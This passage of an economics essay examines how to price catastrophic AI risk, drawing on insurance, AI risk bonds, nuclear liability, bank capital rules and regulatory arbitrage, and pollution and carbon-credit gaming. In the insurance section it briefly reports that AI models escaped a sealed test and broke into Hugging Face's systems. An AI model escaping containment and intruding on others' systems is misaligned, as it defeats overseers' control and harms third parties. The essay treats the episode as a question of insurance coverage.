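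z^−(n + k) × e^(ηz)

Here z is the size of the fall in consumption, measured in logarithms, n is the number of observations, k reflects prior knowledge and η measures risk aversion. The first term is the probability, which shrinks as z grows. The second is how much people in that future would value an extra unit of consumption. It grows exponentially with z and eventually outpaces the fall in probability, however large n is. With n + k at 10 and η at 2, the product is about 0.002 when z is 5, 0.05 when z is 10 and 23,000 when z is 20.

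A z of 20 means dividing consumption by nearly 500 million, which nobody could survive. Weitzman therefore set a floor on consumption at the level where people die, and derived it from how much they would pay to reduce the risk of death. If η is 2 and people value a life at 100 times a year's consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption, and an extra unit of consumption there counts about 10,000 times as much as one today. If they value a life at 1,000 times a year's consumption, which might be more suitable for the end of civilisation, the floor is about 0.1% and the extra unit counts about a million times as much.

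The answer is finite with any such floor, but by Weitzman's "dismal theorem" the answer grows without limit as the value placed on avoiding the catastrophe grows. So the conclusion can depend almost entirely on a number nobody knows how to choose.

### The replies to Weitzman

The climate economist Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the structure of uncertainty and on people's aversion to risk. Weitzman had acknowledged in the original paper that the answer stays finite if economists assume from the start that very large spreads are extremely unlikely, but that its size then depends on that assumption. He made the same point about other ways of removing the infinity, such as cutting off the tail. He thought the only legitimate way to avoid it was to have strong prior knowledge that limits the total damage, as there is when a risk affects just one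 part of a person's wealth. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his "simple basic ideas" than to the mathematics.

Those basic ideas matter more for pricing AI risk than the infinity does. Suppose a regulator values a life at $10 million and ignores future generations. The death of eight billion people would cost $80,000 trillion, which is finite. The fair charge for a one-in-a-million chance of causing it would be $80 billion, and for one in a billion it would be $80 million. The regulator could not learn from past events which of these probabilities was closer to the truth.

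Taking the infinity literally would also give poor guidance. It would seem to justify an unlimited tax on AI, but stopping AI might slightly raise the risk of some other catastrophe, for instance by delaying a defence against pandemics. If both choices have an unlimited expected cost, the calculation cannot rank them.

The dispute matters less where companies pay only through liability after the event. A company cannot pay more than its assets, so a fatter tail of harms beyond that amount raises the expected harm without raising the expected payment.

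### How insurers treat AI

Insurance turns an uncertain future payment into a certain present one, and insurers have a financial reason to estimate the risk well. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists six conditions that make a risk suitable for private insurance. Losses should be accidental and independent of one another, insurers should be able to assess their probability and size, and the largest possible loss should be limited. The premium must be acceptable to both sides, and customers must not cause losses deliberately or become careless once insured.

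AI makes the condition of independence harder to meet, even for ordinary accidents. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million. If their losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million and will almost never pay more than $130 million. But if all the customers use the same AI model and a single fault would affect them all, the insurer faces a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. The expected cost is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital. Leung and colleagues consider customers' reliance on a few models the clearest new problem AI poses for insurance.

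Many insurers are withdrawing from covering AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) reports that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* (PYMNTS) reports that state regulators approved more than 80% of the requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. An earlier filing by W.R. Berkley, first reported in November 2025, proposed to refuse any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A standard exclusion for generative AI, which insurers can add to general liability policies, took effect in January 2026, and in July the organisation that wrote it confirmed it was drafting another for AI agents. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading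 through general and professional liability policies, and that most businesses had not checked their cover.

Other policies neither include nor exclude AI, so insurers and policyholders are unsure who would pay. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A later review by security executives advised companies to check how their policies define a "user". Allen explains that if a user means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover a rogue agent's actions.

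A small specialist market sells AI cover. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers tend to advertise cover for particular problems. Munich Re, for example, emphasises declining model performance, while Coalition emphasises deepfakes. The comparison is based on insurers' public statements, which may differ from what they would pay. These products price a list of familiar failures, and Allen puts their limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer.

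The largest AI developers can buy more cover, but still little compared with a catastrophe. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, which is 0.0006% of the $50 trillion disaster. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Sellers also reports that Anthropic warned in its October prospectus for a public share sale that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity.

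Developers also use contracts to pass risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what that customer paid in the previous twelve months, except for some intellectual property claims. Such a clause leaves the customer to bear losses that the developer might have been better able to prevent, though it does not bind injured third parties.

The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think such worries are exaggerated. They argue that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a dedicated market will develop, as it did for cyberattacks. They may well be right about ordinary business losses, but the specialist market's limits would have to grow a millionfold to cover the $50 trillion disaster. Cyber insurance is also a doubtful model for pricing harm. Allen cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found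 that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and enforced their security requirements inconsistently.

### The nuclear precedent

Insurance for nuclear power was similarly scarce in the 1950s. The United States responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which combined private insurance with government cover for larger losses. Reactor operators must now also share the cost of a serious accident at any one plant, up to a fixed limit. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, modelled on the nuclear industry's.

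Allen doubts the nuclear model would transfer easily to AI. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors at known sites under one federal regulator, and an accident would happen at one site. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once, in industries with different regulators. He proposes a federal backstop more like the American scheme for terrorism insurance, in which the government would cover catastrophic losses above an amount the industry pays itself.

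A backstop can keep insurance available and compensate victims, but it may not give anyone a reason to be careful. If the government covers the largest losses for free, a company pays nothing for the risk of causing them. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, notes that the United States charged nuclear operators for its protection, but set the fee by multiplying each plant's maximum power output by a fixed figure. An operator could lower the fee by building a smaller plant, but not by running the plant more safely.

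Trout proposes that AI developers pay a fee for each large training run, based on the estimated risk of disaster. Because developers would pay beforehand, the fee would work even for disasters that would bankrupt them or end the government, which Trout also describes as judgment-proof against existential risks. The estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, the survey would pay more for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted, such as one that 20% of experts gave when respondents expected 10%.

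Such a survey could reveal what experts privately believe, which would be useful if developers know more than they admit. But honest experts can still be wrong, and there is no record to check their estimates against when a disaster is unprecedented. The government would also choose which disasters to ask about, so the fee would still cover only listed harms.

### AI risk bonds

Some researchers would raise the money from investors instead, through AI risk bonds. A developer would issue a bond that specifies which event triggers a payout, and the investors' money would be held in a protected account. If the event happened, some or all of the money would go to the victims. Otherwise, the investors would get it back with interest. Insurers already use similar bonds for natural disasters. The researchers designed the proposal for failures of present-day AI systems and do not claim that it deals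 with the end of civilisation.

The price on harm would be the extra interest that investors demand. If they care only about average returns and lose everything in a payout, they need a yearly rate of:

interest rate = (safe rate + chance of payout) ÷ (1 − chance of payout)

With a safe rate of 4% and a 1% chance of payout, the bond must pay 5.05% interest. A developer with a $1 billion bond would pay about $10.5 million a year for the risk. Halving the chance of payout would save it about $5.3 million a year. That is a real incentive, but it is tiny compared with the $250 billion that society would gain from halving the risk of the $50 trillion disaster.

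The developer would also write the list. Investors lose money only if a trigger event happens, so a narrow trigger makes the bond safer for them, and they should accept less interest. Supporters expect investors to demand more interest when triggers are too vague or too narrow, but this is plausible only for vague triggers, which make the bond harder to value. A regulator or the potential victims would have to insist on broad triggers.

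Even a broad trigger would not produce a price for the worst disasters. An investor who expects to die in a catastrophe loses no more by holding an AI risk bond than a safe one, so they have no reason to ask for extra interest.

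## How banks responded to charges on listed risks

Since 1988, bank regulators have used capital rules to charge for risk in advance. A bank's capital is roughly the money that belongs to its owners, rather than money borrowed from depositors and other lenders. The owners bear the first losses when loans go bad, so a bank with more capital can lose more before it fails. A bank's failure also harms other banks and the businesses that rely on them for credit. This externality gives owners a reason to run their banks with too little capital.

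### Risk weights

The Basel I agreement of 1988 sorted banks' assets into groups and gave each group a risk weight of 0, 10, 20, 50 or 100%. A bank had to hold capital worth at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets:

required capital = 8% × (w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

Here each A is the value of the bank's assets in one group, and each w is that group's weight. The requirement acts as a price because capital usually costs a bank more than borrowed money. The last column of this example assumes that shareholders expect to earn 5 percentage points a year more than lenders do.

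| €1 billion of | Risk weight | Capital required | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 0% | €0 | €0 |
| Home mortgages | 50% | €40 million | €2 million |
| Company loans | 100% | €80 million | €4 million |

On these figures, a company loan must earn an extra 0.4% a year to cover the charge. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compare such risk-sensitive charges to a tax on polluters. The capital is also available to pay for losses, so the judgment-proof problem weakens the charge less than it weakens damages.

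The groups were so crude that a loan to a shaky company required no more capital than a loan to a strong one, although it earned more interest. A bank could also save capital by keeping an asset's risk and income without the asset counting as its own.

### Commercial paper conduits

Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, studied the largest scheme of this sort. A conduit is a company that a bank or other sponsor sets up solely to buy and hold financial assets. It worked as follows:

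1. The conduit bought assets such as mortgages and securities, usually with the highest credit rating or of similar quality. Most would not be repaid in full for three to five years.
2. It raised the money by selling asset-backed commercial paper, a type of short-term debt that it usually had to repay within 30 days. The main buyers were money market funds, which look for safe investments.
3. When the paper fell due, the conduit sold new paper to repay the old.
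4. The bank guaranteed that investors would get their money back if the conduit could not sell new paper.

The capital charge depended on how the bank worded its guarantee. Under a credit guarantee, the bank had to repay investors whatever happened to the assets, and American regulators required as much capital as if the bank owned them. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank had to repay investors only if the assets were not in default. On paper, this left the default risk with investors, so regulators at first required no capital.

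In practice, investors bore almost none of that risk, because assets took a long time to meet the contracts' definitions of default. Under most contracts, assets counted as in default only after a rating agency downgraded them below investment grade or the share of late payers passed a set threshold. Half of the outstanding paper fell due within 28 days, so worried investors could stop buying new paper and collect their money before that happened.

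A bank that moved $1 billion of company loans into a conduit would have needed $80 million of capital if it backed the conduit with a credit guarantee, and none if it used a liquidity guarantee. From 2004, American regulators required a tenth as much capital for liquidity guarantees as for credit guarantees, or $8 million in this example.

The saving made conduits worthwhile for banks. Deutsche Bank and Bank of New York Mellon each reported conduit income of about 0.1% a year of the amount they had committed. Using the same 5-point gap between the cost of capital and the cost of debt, Acharya and colleagues estimated that the full charge would cost 0.4% a year. A conduit would then have lost about 0.3% a year, whereas at a tenth of the charge it would have made about 0.06%.

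The market stopped growing when the low charge was in doubt and grew again once regulators confirmed it. Growth stopped in late 2001, when American accounting officials began to review conduits, shortly after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had used similar vehicles to hide its debts. Bank regulators confirmed the low charge in July 2004, and commercial banks' paper with liquidity guarantees grew from $500 billion that September to $900 billion in July 2007. Mortgage lenders and structured finance companies, which faced looser capital rules, used liquidity guarantees much less and did not increase their use after 2004. Regulators in Spain and Portugal applied the same charge to assets in conduits as to assets on the balance sheet, and no bank there sponsored a conduit.

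### The run of August 2007

By July 2007 investors held $1.3 trillion of asset-backed commercial paper, more than any other instrument in the American money market. On 9 August the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that had invested in mortgage securities, because it could no longer value those securities. Within a day, the interest rate on conduits' overnight paper rose from about 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's target rate. By December, investors had reduced their holdings to $833 billion.

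Banks had to honour their guarantees, so most of the losses fell on them. Acharya and colleagues used announcements by the rating agency Moody's to trace what happened to investors in each conduit. (Moody's figures add up to slightly more than $1.3 trillion.)

| Guarantee | When the bank had to repay investors | Paper in July 2007 | Share that defaulted by the end of 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Always | $204 billion | 0% |
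| Liquidity | Unless the assets were in default | $844 billion | 0% |
| Extendible notes | Unless the assets were in default, but the conduit could delay repayment, usually by up to 60 days | $243 billion | 7.4% |
| Structured investment vehicle | Unless the assets were in default, but the conduit also had longer-term debt without a guarantee | $104 billion | 16.6% |

Only 2.5% of the paper defaulted. No public figures exist for losses on the assets themselves. If the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value, sponsors lost $68 billion to $204 billion and investors lost $2 billion to $5 billion. Some banks had guaranteed large amounts relative to their capital. Citigroup sponsored $93 billion of paper and had $91 billion of Tier 1 capital, the part of capital best able to absorb losses. ABN Amro, a Dutch bank, sponsored $69 billion of paper and had $31 billion of Tier 1 capital.

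### Evidence on the banks' motive

Acharya and colleagues tested whether banks set up conduits to save capital by examining 126 large American and European banks from 2000 to 2006. They found that weakly capitalised banks sponsored more paper with liquidity guarantees. Such paper was worth 25% of a bank's equity on average, and the figure was about 10 percentage points lower for banks whose ratio of equity to total assets was one standard deviation higher.

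The official capital ratio, Tier 1 capital divided by risk-weighted assets, had no statistically significant relation to this activity. One would expect a weak relation if banks used conduits to keep that ratio steady while their total assets grew. Paper with credit guarantees is a useful check because it offered investors nearly the same protection but saved the bank no capital. Weakly capitalised banks did not sponsor significantly more of it.

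A more favourable explanation for the guarantees is that a bank often knows more than investors about the quality of a conduit's assets, and having to cover losses gives it good reason to choose them carefully. Acharya and colleagues accept that guarantees can serve this purpose, but point out that it would not normally require the bank to keep all the risk. This purpose also does not explain why weaker banks favoured the type of guarantee that saved capital.

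Investors in the banks may have restrained them somewhat. Chen (2022), in *Market Discipline and Regulatory Arbitrage*, studied American banks that gave liquidity guarantees. When more of the guaranteed commercial paper fell due overnight, its holders could leave sooner, so the banks would bear more of any loss. A one-standard-deviation increase in the overnight share lowered the market's valuation of a typical guarantor by 0.6% to 0.8%. Chen also found that guarantors had Tier 1 ratios 1.2 to 2.6 percentage points higher than otherwise similar banks, even after correcting for the low charge on conduits.

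The two studies make different comparisons, so this result may not conflict with the finding about weak banks. Acharya and colleagues mainly tracked each bank's ratio of equity to total assets over time, in Europe as well as America. Chen compared the Tier 1 ratios of American banks with similar sizes and balance sheets. A bank might set up more conduits as its equity ratio fell and still have a higher Tier 1 ratio than its peers. Shareholders have a reason to price only the losses they expect to bear. Their discipline may have made guarantors safer, but it did not prevent a run on a $1.3 trillion market.

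Conduits also explain only part of the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. The losses began with bad mortgage lending, and conduits mainly affected who bore them and how quickly the crisis spread. Investment banks such as Lehman Brothers sponsored less than 1% of conduits' commercial paper at the start of 2007, so conduits explain little about their collapse. Limited liability and the expectation of government rescues can also lead banks to take the same risks at the same time, whether or not the capital rules have a loophole.

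### How far this was a shift to an unlisted risk

Conduits are a clear case of regulatory arbitrage, which means rearranging an activity, without changing its substance, so that a rule no longer applies or costs less to follow. The banks kept the risk of borrowers defaulting, which was on the regulators' list, but avoided the charge by changing the legal form of their promise.

But conduits also added an unpriced risk, because they financed loans lasting several years with debt that investors could refuse to renew within weeks. Regulators charged for losses on the assets but not for the danger that investors would all leave at once. That danger affected many banks together and was small except in a severe downturn, so it resembled the hidden risk that a fund manager can take while reporting steady gains.

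The risk of a run was foreseeable. Bank runs are centuries old, regulators had a separate category for liquidity risk, and in 2003 Moody's openly described the capital saving as an advantage of conduits. In this respect, the risk was more like NOx in Ireland than like a catastrophe nobody had imagined. The case is therefore good evidence that companies will move towards a known risk that carries no charge, but only indirect evidence about risks nobody has identified, which banks could not have sought out deliberately.

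### Banks that set their own charges

The next version of the rules, Basel II, was meant to replace the flat charge, which was the same for strong and weak companies, with a more accurate one. From 2007, large banks could use their own statistical models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default, and a formula turned the estimate into a risk weight. Other banks kept to fixed weights.

Behn and colleagues studied this in Germany, using central bank records of individual loans. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates determined the charge on some of its loans but not on others. This let the researchers compare two banks that lent to the same company in the same year. Both banks estimated the company's chance of default, but only one could save capital by lowering its estimate.

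Banks' estimates of default rates were lower when they determined the charge, and actual default rates on those loans were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than predicted. A predicted rate of 1%, for instance, would mean an actual rate of 1.5% to 2%. Loans under the new approach had lower risk weights than loans still waiting to be approved for it, but they defaulted more often and lost more money. The pattern appeared every year until the data ended in 2012, through a downturn and a recovery.

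Honest mistakes could explain some of these results, but the banks also charged higher interest on the loans their models rated as safer, which suggests they knew about the extra risk. They might instead have charged more because those borrowers had few other lenders to choose from. To examine this, Behn and colleagues used the formula, in which a small cut in estimated risk saves much more capital on a safe-looking loan than on a risky one. Banks underestimated risk more on the safe-looking loans, and also where they could estimate the size of losses as well as the chance of default.

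According to a Cato Institute summary of the research, banks that adopted the models saw their capital charges fall and increased their lending by about 9% compared with other banks.

The German banks' behaviour differs from a shift because the risk of default was on the list throughout. The banks lowered the measured risk without lowering the risk itself, whereas a shift can happen even if every measurement is accurate. Independent estimates, or penalties for models that turn out to be too optimistic, could correct the banks' underestimates, but they would not add a missing harm to the list. An AI developer would have much the same incentive to underestimate risk if its own safety tests determined its charge.

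A low charge can also increase the risk it is supposed to reflect. Behn and colleagues cite an argument by Viral Acharya that low risk weights on mortgage securities attracted so many banks that these securities became important to the whole financial system. A weight that was correct when few banks held the securities could be far too low once most banks did.

### An unweighted ratio beside the weighted charges

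After the crisis, regulators added a rule that ignores risk weights. The leverage ratio is a bank's capital divided by its total exposures, and the Basel III rules set a minimum of 3%. A bank now has to satisfy both rules. Leaving aside differences in what counts as capital and the extra buffers that regulators add, the requirement is:

required capital = the larger of (8% × weighted assets) and (3% × total exposures)

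Suppose a bank has €100 billion of assets with an average risk weight of 50%. The weighted rule requires €4 billion of capital and the leverage ratio requires €3 billion, so the weighted rule sets the bank's minimum. If the bank lowers its average weight to 20%, by using optimistic models or buying assets whose weights are too low, the weighted requirement falls to €1.6 billion, but the bank must still hold €3 billion to meet the leverage ratio. Once the average weight is below 37.5%, lowering it further saves no capital.

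The leverage ratio doesn't depend on estimates of how risky each asset is, so it can provide some protection against risks that the risk weights miss. For example, euro-area government bonds had a risk weight of zero in 2009, when investors began to doubt that some governments could repay their debts. Acharya and colleagues note that holding these bonds lowered banks' leverage ratios but not their risk-weighted capital ratios.

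Regulators still have to decide what counts as an exposure. American banks faced a simpler leverage test before the crisis, but it failed to cover conduits. Accounting rules generally required a bank to include its conduits' assets on its balance sheet, but made an exception if it sold the "expected loss" to someone else. Based on past data, this loss was only about 0.1% of the assets. Banks sold notes that covered this small loss and kept nearly all the risk of a severe one. Citibank restructured conduits with $93 billion of commercial paper in this way, leaving less than $1 billion of their assets on its balance sheet. In 2010 regulators announced the end of the low capital charge for conduits, and the American leverage ratio adopted in 2013 also counts some off-balance-sheet exposures.

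Evidence that the leverage ratio works is encouraging but indirect. Acharya and colleagues cite research showing that simple ratios predicted bank failures in the early 1990s about as well as risk-weighted ones, and predicted banks' share returns better during the 2007 crisis. But before the crisis, regulators mainly targeted risk-weighted ratios, so banks had more reason to manipulate them. A simple ratio might become less informative once banks have as much reason to manipulate it.

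The leverage ratio can also encourage banks to hold riskier assets. When it determines how much capital a bank needs, a safe government bond requires as much capital as a risky loan of the same size. The bank can then replace the bond with the loan and earn more, and it needs no extra capital until the risk-weighted rule requires more than the leverage ratio does. In the example, the bank could raise its average risk weight from 20% to 37.5% before reaching that point.

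### Changes in 2025 and 2026

American regulators gave this incentive as a reason for relaxing the rule. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2025) is meant to make the leverage ratio a backstop that seldom decides how much capital the largest banks need. The regulators were particularly concerned that the old version discouraged banks from trading US government bonds. They still consider an unweighted ratio useful where risk is hard to measure.

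The old rule added a buffer of 2% to the 3% minimum for the largest banking groups. The new buffer is half of a surcharge that increases with a group's size and importance to the financial system. A group with a surcharge of 2% therefore has to meet a ratio of 4% instead of 5%. The change took effect on 1 April 2026, though banks could adopt it from January. Aiken, Hewko and colleagues (2025) estimated in a memo recommending the change, *Final rule to modify the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio standards*, that it would lower the groups' total Tier 1 requirements by $13 billion, or less than 2%. Requirements for the banks within those groups would fall by about $219 billion, but other rules would keep almost all of that money inside the groups.

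Critics told the regulators that the change would make the financial system less safe without helping the bond market. Aiken and colleagues acknowledged that banks might take on more debt through risks that the weights do not fully capture, such as zero-weight securities that are not entirely safe. In October, Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, said banks were using the extra room to hold more government bonds. The regulators wanted this response, but it gives little indication of how the banks would fare in a crisis.

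The United States has moved towards the simpler rule for small banks. In September, Walker (2026) reported in *CBLR overhaul opens door to 348 more banks* that an overhaul lets another 348 community banks choose to meet a leverage ratio instead of the weighted requirements.

Britain has proposed a similar relaxation for large banks. According to Cyprus Mail's *Bank of England announces plan to relax bank capital requirements* (2026), the leverage ratio had become the deciding rule for three of the country's seven major banks. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026) proposes removing one buffer, cutting the minimum from 3.25% to 3%, and adding a 0.25% buffer that regulators could release in a crisis. Together, these changes would lower the leverage ratio required of large banks by about 0.2 percentage points.

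The Bank of England attributes part of the pressure on banks to a fall in average risk weights. It sees some evidence that lending has become safer, but also reports growth in complex and opaque lending, where errors in measuring risk are more likely and the leverage ratio may be most useful. In late October, HM Treasury still described the reforms as proposals in its *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026) and asked for them as quickly as possible. On 1 December, Alexander (2026) reported in *UK leverage ratio relief may not boost gilts intermediation* that an industry panel doubted the relief would do much for trading in British government bonds.

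## How polluters and drug makers responded to lists

The banks moved towards a risk that regulators already knew about. Polluters have often done the same, for example by sending waste into a river instead of the air. Makers of illegal drugs have gone further by selling new substances that were not yet on any list.

Most of the rules in these cases are limits or bans, not prices. A limit works like a price that is zero up to a threshold and then jumps to the level of the penalty. Companies shift to unlisted harms under much the same conditions, but a ban may push them harder than a moderate price would, because they cannot lawfully pay to carry on. Regulators who set limits sometimes choose the equipment too, in which case any new harm comes partly from their choice and not from the company's own search. These cases are therefore better evidence of the direction in which agents move than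 of how far a price would move them.

### Air pollution that moved into water

Under the Clean Air Act, the US government limits the concentration of six pollutants in the air. If a single monitor in a county records a level above a limit, the state has to bring the county's pollution back below it, usually by giving plants stricter permits. Plants in other counties face looser rules.

In *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution*, Gibson (2019) used this difference to test whether companies shift their pollution. Regulated plants released 105% more into water. When an average plant came under the rules, its company's unregulated plants released 11% more into the air.

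The working paper *Regulation-induced pollution substitution* (Gibson, 2016) uses data from 1992 to 2014 from a public register to which large American plants must report their releases of hundreds of chemicals. It concentrates on particulates, the fine particles in smoke and dust. Plants cut their emissions only if they were within about a kilometre of a monitor that had recorded levels above the limit, so Gibson counted only those plants as regulated. Their particulate emissions into the air fell by 38%. As a check, Gibson looked at plants that had no reason to respond because they released nothing into the air, and found no significant change in their water pollution.

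By weight, the extra water pollution was smaller than the cut in air pollution. Plants released about six times as much into the air as into water, so a typical regulated plant might have cut its air releases from 600 pounds to about 370 while its water releases rose from 100 pounds to about 205. Its total releases would have fallen from 700 pounds to about 575. Whether the harm also fell depends on which chemicals went into the water and who drank it.

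The increase at other plants cancelled more of the gain. The working paper put that increase at 13%. It found that the average regulated company cut emissions by 4,772 pounds at its regulated plants and added 2,740 pounds at its other plants, which offset 57% of the cut. With the later estimate of 11%, the same calculation gives an offset of about half. But the extra emissions went to counties with cleaner air and, on average, a third as many people, so Gibson thinks the net effect on welfare may still have been positive.

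Much of the water pollution was unlisted or barely listed. The register covered 689 chemicals, while the priority list under the Clean Water Act named 126. Pollutants probably moved from air to water most often through wet scrubbers, which spray water and chemicals through exhaust gases to trap pollutants and leave dirty water behind. *Cleansing the Air at the Expense of Waterways* (Duhigg, 2009) described a power plant near Pittsburgh whose owner installed scrubbers after five states sued over its air pollution. The scrubbers were meant to trap more than 150,000 tons of pollutants a year. The plant then discharged tens of thousands of gallons of wastewater a day into the Monongahela River, which supplied drinking water to 350,000 people. The New Republic's *Clean Air, Dirty Water?* noted that no federal regulations specifically governed what power plants discharged into rivers or landfills.

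The US Environmental Protection Agency eventually proposed tighter limits on power plants' wastewater (EPA, 2013). It expected discharges to rise as air pollution controls captured more pollutants and transferred them to water. In 2015 it adopted a rule aimed at this waste. As in Ireland, the fix came after people could see and measure the harm.

### Studies that found little shifting

Earlier studies mostly found no such effect. In 2003, Michael Greenstone examined the American iron and steel industry from 1987 to 1997. In counties under stricter rules, total releases of lead, particulates and the pollutants that form ozone fell. Releases into the air fell by about as much as releases into everything else, as would be expected if the two were complements rather than substitutes. Gibson cites another study that found no shift among chemical manufacturers.

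Gibson offers two reasons for the difference. Earlier studies treated every plant in an offending county as regulated, so they averaged the plants that responded with a larger number that did not. These studies also measured yearly changes in emissions, but a plant that installs new equipment makes one large cut, after which most of its yearly changes are close to zero. The explanation is credible because the large effects disappeared when Gibson applied the older methods to the newer data.

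Gibson's result has weaknesses too. Companies mostly report estimates from engineering models, not measurements. Moving the one-kilometre boundary still gives an increase in water pollution, but for some boundaries the increase is not statistically significant. The two studies also conflict most where they overlap. In primary metals, the group that includes iron and steel, Gibson estimated that regulated plants cut air emissions by only 4% and increased water emissions by 219%. Few plants in that industry were regulated, so these figures are imprecise.

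A study from China had a similar result to Gibson's. Xiang, Fan and Yu's *From Air to Water* examined a 2001 policy that imposed stricter air standards on certain cities. It compared heavily polluting manufacturers inside and outside the policy between 1998 and 2005. Regulated firms cut sulphur dioxide by 15.9%, but chemical oxygen demand, a standard measure of water pollution, rose by 11.0%. Firms that added equipment such as wet scrubbers to the end of an existing process accounted for most of the increase. Firms that changed the process itself cut sulphur dioxide without polluting more water. Their approach resembled plan C in the three-plan example, an option with less of both harms.

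Together, these studies make it likely that strict air rules push some plants to pollute water, though not in every industry. None of them tests a price directly. The closest is economist Hilary Sigman's 1996 study of chlorinated solvents. According to Gibson, she found no shift in response to the Clean Air Act, but found that companies released solvents by other routes when hazardous waste disposal became more expensive.

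### Credits for destroying HFC-23

One scheme did use a price, paying companies to destroy the greenhouse gas HFC-23. The gas is an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and an ingredient of some plastics. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, factories in developing countries could destroy HFC-23 and sell credits to polluters in rich countries, who used them instead of cutting their own emissions. Each credit stood for one ton of carbon dioxide.

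*The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) explains why destroying HFC-23 for credits was so profitable. The gas warms the climate far more than carbon dioxide does, so destroying one ton earned 11,700 credits. The equipment cost about $13.6 million to install and only about $35,000 a year to run.

Suppose a credit sells for €10, and a factory makes 10,000 tons of refrigerant. If HFC-23 amounts to 1.5% of output, the factory destroys 150 tons and earns about €17.6 million. If it lets the share rise to 3%, it destroys 300 tons and earns €35.1 million, so it makes more money by running its process badly. A tax of €117,000 on each ton released would also have given the factory a reason to destroy the gas, but no reason to make more, because destroying it would only have avoided the tax.

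The factories seem to have responded to the credits. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that they produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. The crediting rules also appeared to be the main influence on how much refrigerant they made. According to Carbon Market Watch (2011), a campaign group that had asked for an investigation, the scheme's board suspended the crediting method in 2010 after a United Nations panel confirmed that it had major loopholes. The European Union barred companies in its carbon market from using the credits after April 2013.

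The damage came from the credits, since the factories destroyed the extra gas and it did little direct harm. If a factory made a ton of HFC-23 only to destroy it, the buyers of its 11,700 credits could emit 11,700 tons of carbon dioxide that they would otherwise have had to cut, with no matching reduction elsewhere.

Munnings and colleagues argue that critics counted the undeserved credits but not the cuts that earned no credits. Most of the rules capped each factory's credits according to its past output and its lowest past share of HFC-23, or 3% if that was lower. Factories could raise the cap by producing more before the end of 2004, because regulators announced the scheme in 2003 and used data up to 2004. After that, the cap stayed the same while demand for the refrigerant grew. A factory with a cap of 100 tons that would have released 120 tons without the scheme destroyed the other 20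 without credit. For 12 projects in China and Mexico, Munnings and colleagues found it likely that these uncredited cuts nearly equalled the undeserved credits, so that the projects had little net effect on emissions.

That estimate depends on how much the factories would have released without the scheme, which nobody can observe. The researchers used three scenarios, ranging from no factory installing the equipment without the credits to all of them doing so by 2015. If the estimate is right, a crude cap undid much of the damage from a badly designed reward, but it didn't stop the gaming, which still made some owners richer without benefiting the climate.

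A parallel scheme for industrialised countries, including Russia, had fewer safeguards and let the host government approve projects and issue most of the credits. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) describes research into four Russian projects that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride, an even stronger greenhouse gas. At one plant, the rate of sulphur hexafluoride generation rose from a historical 2% to 16.9% after the plant began to claim credits. Three of the projects started with safeguards that were later removed, and the fourth never had any. Russia also had little reason to police the credits, because its industry had shrunk so much after the Soviet Union collapsed that the country could easily meet its own target.

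### What happened after the credits

The credits at least paid for destruction that someone checked. Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3*, compared countries' reports with atmospheric measurements of HFC-23. The two agreed closely from 1995 to 2014, including in 2010 and 2011, when factories in developing countries destroyed nearly 10,000 tonnes a year under the credit scheme.

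From 2015, a few countries reported destroying or reusing far more of the gas, but emissions measured in the air did not fall to match. Since 2020 the Kigali Amendment, an international agreement, has required countries that ratify it to destroy this by-product as far as practicable. In 2023 the world still released about 14,200 tonnes, 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes more than expected from countries' reports.

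Montzka and colleagues do not know why HFC-23 emissions are higher than reported. Factories may have destroyed less of the gas than they claimed, or there may be an unidentified source. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (2024) favours the first explanation. Eastern China accounts for about 40% of the gap, but scientists have no measurements for many other regions.

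The timing fits the idea that factories stopped destroying HFC-23 once nobody paid them to, but does not prove it. A requirement to destroy the gas avoids the credits' main flaw, which was that they gave factories a reason to make more of it. But a requirement that relies on the factories' own reports may achieve less than a flawed payment that depends on inspection.

### Sulphur dioxide trading

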